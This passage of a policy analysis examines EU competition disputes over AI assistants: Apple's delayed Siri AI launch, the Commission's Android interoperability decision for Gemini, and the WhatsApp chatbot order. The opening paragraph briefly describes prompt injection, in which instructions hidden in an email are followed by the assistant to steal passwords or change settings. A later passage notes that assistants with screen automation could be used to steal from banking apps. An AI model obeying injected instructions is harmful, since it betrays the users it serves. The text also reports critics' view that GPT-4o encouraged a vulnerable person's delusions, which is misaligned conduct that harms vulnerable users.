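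Apple objected that the Commission's reading of the law would let any other company's assistant on an iPhone read and send messages, make purchases, open files and control other apps, without the user seeing and controlling each step. Security researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or change account settings. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email, which the assistant then follows as if they came from its user.

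That danger is real, but it applies to Siri AI too. A rival might be more or less careful than Apple. Apple's argument is strongest when the developer is small and little-known, because consent offers users little protection if they can't judge whom to trust.

Apple proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants use the same functions as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

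Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*. He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law. During that time, other assistants would not have had the same chance as Siri AI with iPhone users. He added that Google powers Siri AI. Since Google also owns Android, a long head start for Siri AI could have strengthened Google's technology on both of Europe's main phone systems.

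Apple and the Commission both describe a plan in which Siri AI would launch first and rivals would get full access later. Apple calls this a gradual rollout, and the Commission calls it an exemption. Apple didn't specify in its statement which functions rivals would have had on the first day, so outsiders can't tell how large Apple's head start would have been. If Siri AI had launched in September 2026, the 18-month period would have lasted until March 2028.

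The public statements also do not show whether the Commission objected to the intermediary itself. The law allows protective measures, so the Commission might have accepted a Trusted System Agent that was ready at launch and served every assistant equally.

Siri AI's release on Macs doesn't settle whether Apple is sincere, because its concern is about opening the system to others, which it has no duty to do on a Mac. But Mac owners can already give an app permission to record the screen and control other apps, a risk Apple evidently considers manageable. Apple could reply that a phone is a more tempting target because people carry it everywhere and use it for payments and for the codes that protect their other accounts.

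mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) argued that Apple could also have launched Siri AI without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. A version that used only functions already open to other apps would have given rivals no new access to request. Apple may have thought such a version too limited to be called Siri AI, but the option weakens the claim that the law left it no choice.

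### Is the delay a bargaining tool?

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks Apple is using the delay as leverage, hoping that disappointed customers will pressure the Commission. According to MacTechNews' account of his newsletter, other critics suspect that Apple wanted the 18 months to sign up as many iCloud subscribers as possible before rivals could compete on equal terms.

The suspicion fits Apple's wider aims. In its response to the first review of the Digital Markets Act, Apple (2025) recommended repealing the law or, failing that, moving enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency. It also wanted the enforcer to consult data protection and cybersecurity agencies. That request could reflect a genuine concern about security, a wish for a friendlier regulator, or both.

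Suppose, using invented figures, that Siri AI would earn Apple $10 million a week in the EU if rivals had equal access, and $15 million a week if they did not. Apple would lose $260 million by holding out for 26 weeks instead of launching with equal access now. An 18-month head start would then bring in an extra $390 million. Apple would do better to hold out if it thought it had more than a two-in-three chance of getting the head start. A lower chance would be enough if winning a concession on Siri AI also helped Apple resist opening other functions, or influenced countries considering similar laws.

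Apple is unlikely to lose its default placement by delaying the newer Siri in Europe, because iPhones there still have the older Siri and rival assistants still lack the deep access that Apple would have to grant them.

The delay does lose Apple sales, though. Its HomeView, a tablet with a speaker for controlling the home, went on sale on November 13, but not in the EU. Apple might accept that loss whether its objection is sincere or a bargaining tactic, so the loss doesn't show which it is.

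A simpler explanation for part of the wait is that Siri AI may not be finished. mobiFlip suspects this, and notes that the test version lacks many languages. Apple added more languages on October 26, but German was not among those planned for 2026, so many Europeans would have had to use the assistant in a foreign language even without the dispute.

### Where the talks stand

The tone has improved since June. Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, held a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). Apple released the new iPhone software on September 14 without Siri AI for EU users. On October 13 it added a sentence to the small print of its European announcements, saying it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward. In *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, Schwuchow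 (2026) took this as a hopeful sign.

The journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event in late October that the outlook was better than the small print suggested, mobiFlip reported on November 2. This account is second-hand, and Apple had still given no date. Gurman wrote in early October that a delay of about five months was the best case. mobiFlip guesses that Siri AI will arrive in spring 2027.

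### Earlier delays had several causes

Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Siri AI is the second part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's family of AI features, to reach Europe late. Markeviciute (2026) wrote for Euronews that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU. Their reasons differ, and only some involve access for rivals.

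| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy law |
| Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 months | Probably rules on combining personal data |
| AI Overviews | May 2024 | March 2025, in some countries | 10 months | Not established |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Access for rivals, according to Apple |
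| Live Translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Access for rivals, according to Apple |

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it held back Apple Intelligence, saying that having to open its system could endanger privacy and security. The March 2025 release also added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain part of the delay. Article 6(7) of the Act more clearly delayed Live Translation, which translates conversations through Apple's earphones. Apple said it needed extra engineering work to comply, and the feature arrived three months late. The rule can therefore cause a short delay while engineers make a feature compliant.

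The Digital Markets Act probably also delayed the EU launch of Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, but through a rule unrelated to opening an operating system. That rule restricts a gatekeeper from combining personal data from two services without the user's consent, and people signed up for Threads with their Instagram accounts. Meta's managers cited the complexity of upcoming European laws. When Threads reached the EU, people could browse it without a profile.

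Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act probably didn't cause the delay to AI Overviews, because they appear on Google's search page and don't depend on reserved phone functions. Google may have been concerned about the Act's ban on favouring its own services in search results, about publishers' rights or about the quality of answers in other languages.

Google delayed Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected that the company had not provided enough information about how the chatbot would protect personal data. That delay came from the EU's general privacy law, which applies to start-ups as well as gatekeepers. Weakening Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act would not prevent a similar delay.

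### The Android decision of July 2026

Gemini was already available on Android and had functions that rivals lacked, so the Commission had to decide how soon Google must share them. It opened proceedings in January 2026 and adopted its decision on July 16. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but Google can challenge it in court. It carries no fine and takes no position on whether Google has broken the law.

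The decision covers 11 functions. Google may demand a certificate for five of them.

| Function | What an assistant can do with it | Certificate allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open when the user presses | No |
| Wake word | Open when the user speaks, even with the screen off | No |
| Central access to app data | Search what other apps have stored on the phone | Yes |
| Context-aware suggestions | Offer a flight number during a call without being asked | Yes |
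| Live sensor data | Use the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| App actions | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate a shopping app in a hidden window | Yes |
| System settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Use AI models already installed on the phone | No |
| Rivals' on-device models | Install and run their own models on the phone | No |
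| Background running | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google has to open these functions in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. It has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. Someone could then ask Gemini for directions and ChatGPT for a recipe without changing a setting.

Google also can't reserve the functions for whichever assistant is the default. That should make the default less valuable, because a rival could offer the same functions without it. In the testing-time formula, halving the value of a placement adds about three and a half weeks of testing, all else equal. The effect may be smaller in practice, since people still discover assistants through default placement.

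When Google improves one of the 11 functions, rivals must get the improvement at the same time as Gemini, so Google can no longer launch it for Gemini a year before opening it to others. Google must either have rivals' access ready before the European launch, as Apple would with Siri AI, or leave the improvement off European phones.

Rivals that get access on the same day as Gemini may not be ready to launch that day. If Google switches on a new kind of screen automation in March and a rival needs four months to build on it, Gemini still has a four-month lead. The European Commission requires Google to provide full documentation and let developers test the access, including in beta versions, so the length of Gemini's lead will depend on how early testing begins.

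The deadline could also start a race, since several companies may want an assistant with the new functions ready when Android 18 comes out. But a company that misses the date can launch a month later, because no exclusive contract is at stake. Missing it should hurt a company less than losing a place on a new phone.

The Commission gave Google just over a year to open Gemini's reserved functions to rivals, but refused Apple's 18-month plan. The Commission can defend the difference because it set Google a timetable for meeting an existing duty, and did not exempt Google from Article 6(7), which has applied to it since March 2024. Even so, Europeans can use those functions in Gemini while rivals wait, but can't use Siri AI on an iPhone at all. A company that launches first and argues about access later may therefore do better under Article 6(7) than one that asks beforehand, unless the Commission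 opens a separate investigation that can end in a fine.

A companion decision requires Google, from January 2027, to share search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search. This could help rivals in much the same way as the data-sharing rules in the American judgment. Before sharing data, Google may assess whether a company poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks.

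### Safety as a condition of access

For the five restricted functions, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and system integrity. The conditions must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google can't add commercial requirements. It must publish a draft by February 1, 2027 for the Commission and other companies to comment on. By May 1, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks.

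A developer that wants to use all 11 functions on August 1 has to apply about four weeks earlier, by about July 4. Under the EU's Code of Practice, about four weeks is also appropriate for most outside evaluations. But an assessor with a list of conditions will mostly check for known problems and may have little time to look for faults nobody has thought of.

Certification gives developers a commercial reason to test before they apply. Suppose an assistant has a 40 percent chance of failing, and a failure adds six weeks for repairs and another assessment. The expected delay is 2.4 weeks. If one more week of testing halves the chance of failure, the expected delay falls by 1.2 weeks, so the assistant reaches the market 0.2 weeks sooner on average.

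The check doesn't cover live data from the microphone, camera and screen, because this is not among the five functions for which Google can require a certificate. Users must still consent, under the same conditions as for Gemini, and privacy law applies. Conditions on privacy and security may also miss other harms. An assistant could protect data and still encourage a vulnerable person's delusions, as critics said GPT-4o did.

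Updates are harder to handle because developers can change the model behind an assistant at any time. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. A developer working at that speed would nearly always have an application pending if every new model needed a four-week assessment. But a certificate that covered all later versions might soon no longer match the product. A workable rule might require a new assessment only for changes that affect the restricted functions.

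The main objection to the scheme is that Google would help judge its own rivals. Google writes the conditions and could favour methods that Gemini already uses. For instance, it might require assistants to process certain data on the phone, which would be easy for Google but difficult for a company that runs its models on servers. Microsoft's complaint about Intel's testing in 1995 similarly helped Microsoft keep out a competitor.

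The Commission says independent third parties will certify assistants "along with Google". This could mean that a developer can choose between Google and an independent body, so Google can't block it alone, or that it needs approval from both, which would give Google a veto. The four-week limit prevents Google from delaying a decision indefinitely, but not from rejecting an application.

It would be fairer if an independent body assessed Gemini against the same conditions and published the result. The Commission describes certification of third-party apps. If Gemini doesn't have to pass, the scheme could make rivals safer while users learn nothing about the assistant that most Android phones already have.

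Removing the checks would also be a mistake. Screen automation lets an assistant press buttons in a shopping or banking app while the owner isn't watching. A dishonest developer could use it to steal, and so could an attacker who exploits a careless developer's assistant.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that companies such as OpenAI could no longer offer general-purpose chatbots there. Meta's own assistant would have been the only one left. Italy's competition authority was the first to act, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms in Italy during a full investigation, about three weeks before the ban was due to apply to chatbots already on the service.

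The European Commission opened its own case that month. Meta then offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, called too high for competitors to sustain. On June 9, 2026, the Commission issued a temporary order requiring Meta to restore free access across the EU within five working days, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). It was the first order of this kind since 2019.

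Meta said it would appeal, complaining that some of the world's largest companies would get for free a service that European businesses pay for. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reported that the order lasts until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, whichever comes first, and that the investigation has no deadline. The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected several arguments from Meta, none of them about whether the chatbots were safe. Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified keeping them out and that the fee had restored real access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

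Both authorities used ordinary competition law instead of Article 6(7), and they moved much faster than the Commission had in its case over Google's Android contracts, where the last appeal ended eight years after the fine. Ribera said that speed mattered because AI markets develop quickly and companies might have to leave the market before an investigation ended.

Meta could restore access in days because the chatbots had worked on WhatsApp before. The chatbots also need far less access than a phone's assistant. A WhatsApp chatbot receives the messages people send it, but it can't read the rest of the screen or operate a banking app. There is less to secure, so a short deadline is less dangerous than on Android.

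The order may slightly reduce the pressure to launch early. If Meta could close WhatsApp to rivals whenever it liked, a developer would have reason to release a chatbot quickly and win users before Meta shut it out. Access until 2029 removes much of that reason, although the developer might lose access sooner if Meta wins its appeal or the investigation ends in Meta's favour.

### Did a later launch mean a safer one?

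Bard is the best example of a European delay that changed a product. Between the Irish regulator's objection in June 2023 and the EU launch in July, Google gave users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report to the regulator three months later. These changes improved privacy, but they don't show that Google spent longer testing whether Bard gave false or harmful answers.

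Article 6(7) has a weaker record. Apple did extra work on Live Translation to comply with the access rules, and it has not described any added safety testing. For Siri AI, Apple designed the Trusted System Agent because it expected to have to give rivals access, so the rule seems to have prompted some security work. But Apple has published no test results for the agent, and the Commission says Apple never made a concrete proposal that complied with the law.

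Europeans may still benefit from waiting. By spring 2027, iPhone owners elsewhere will have used Siri AI for about half a year, and Apple will have had time to fix the faults found by them and by Mac owners in the EU. This resembles a staged release, but Apple didn't choose the stages to limit risk, and it exposed hundreds of millions of people outside the EU at once.

The delay also keeps developers in the EU from testing Siri AI with their own apps on an iPhone. A fault that appears only with a Dutch banking app or a German train app might therefore go unnoticed until the European launch.

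To show that the delay made Siri AI safer, Apple would need to publish what it tested after September 2026, what it found and what it changed before the EU launch. If Apple instead releases the version Americans are already using, Europeans will get a more mature product than Americans got in September, but no safer than what Americans have by then.
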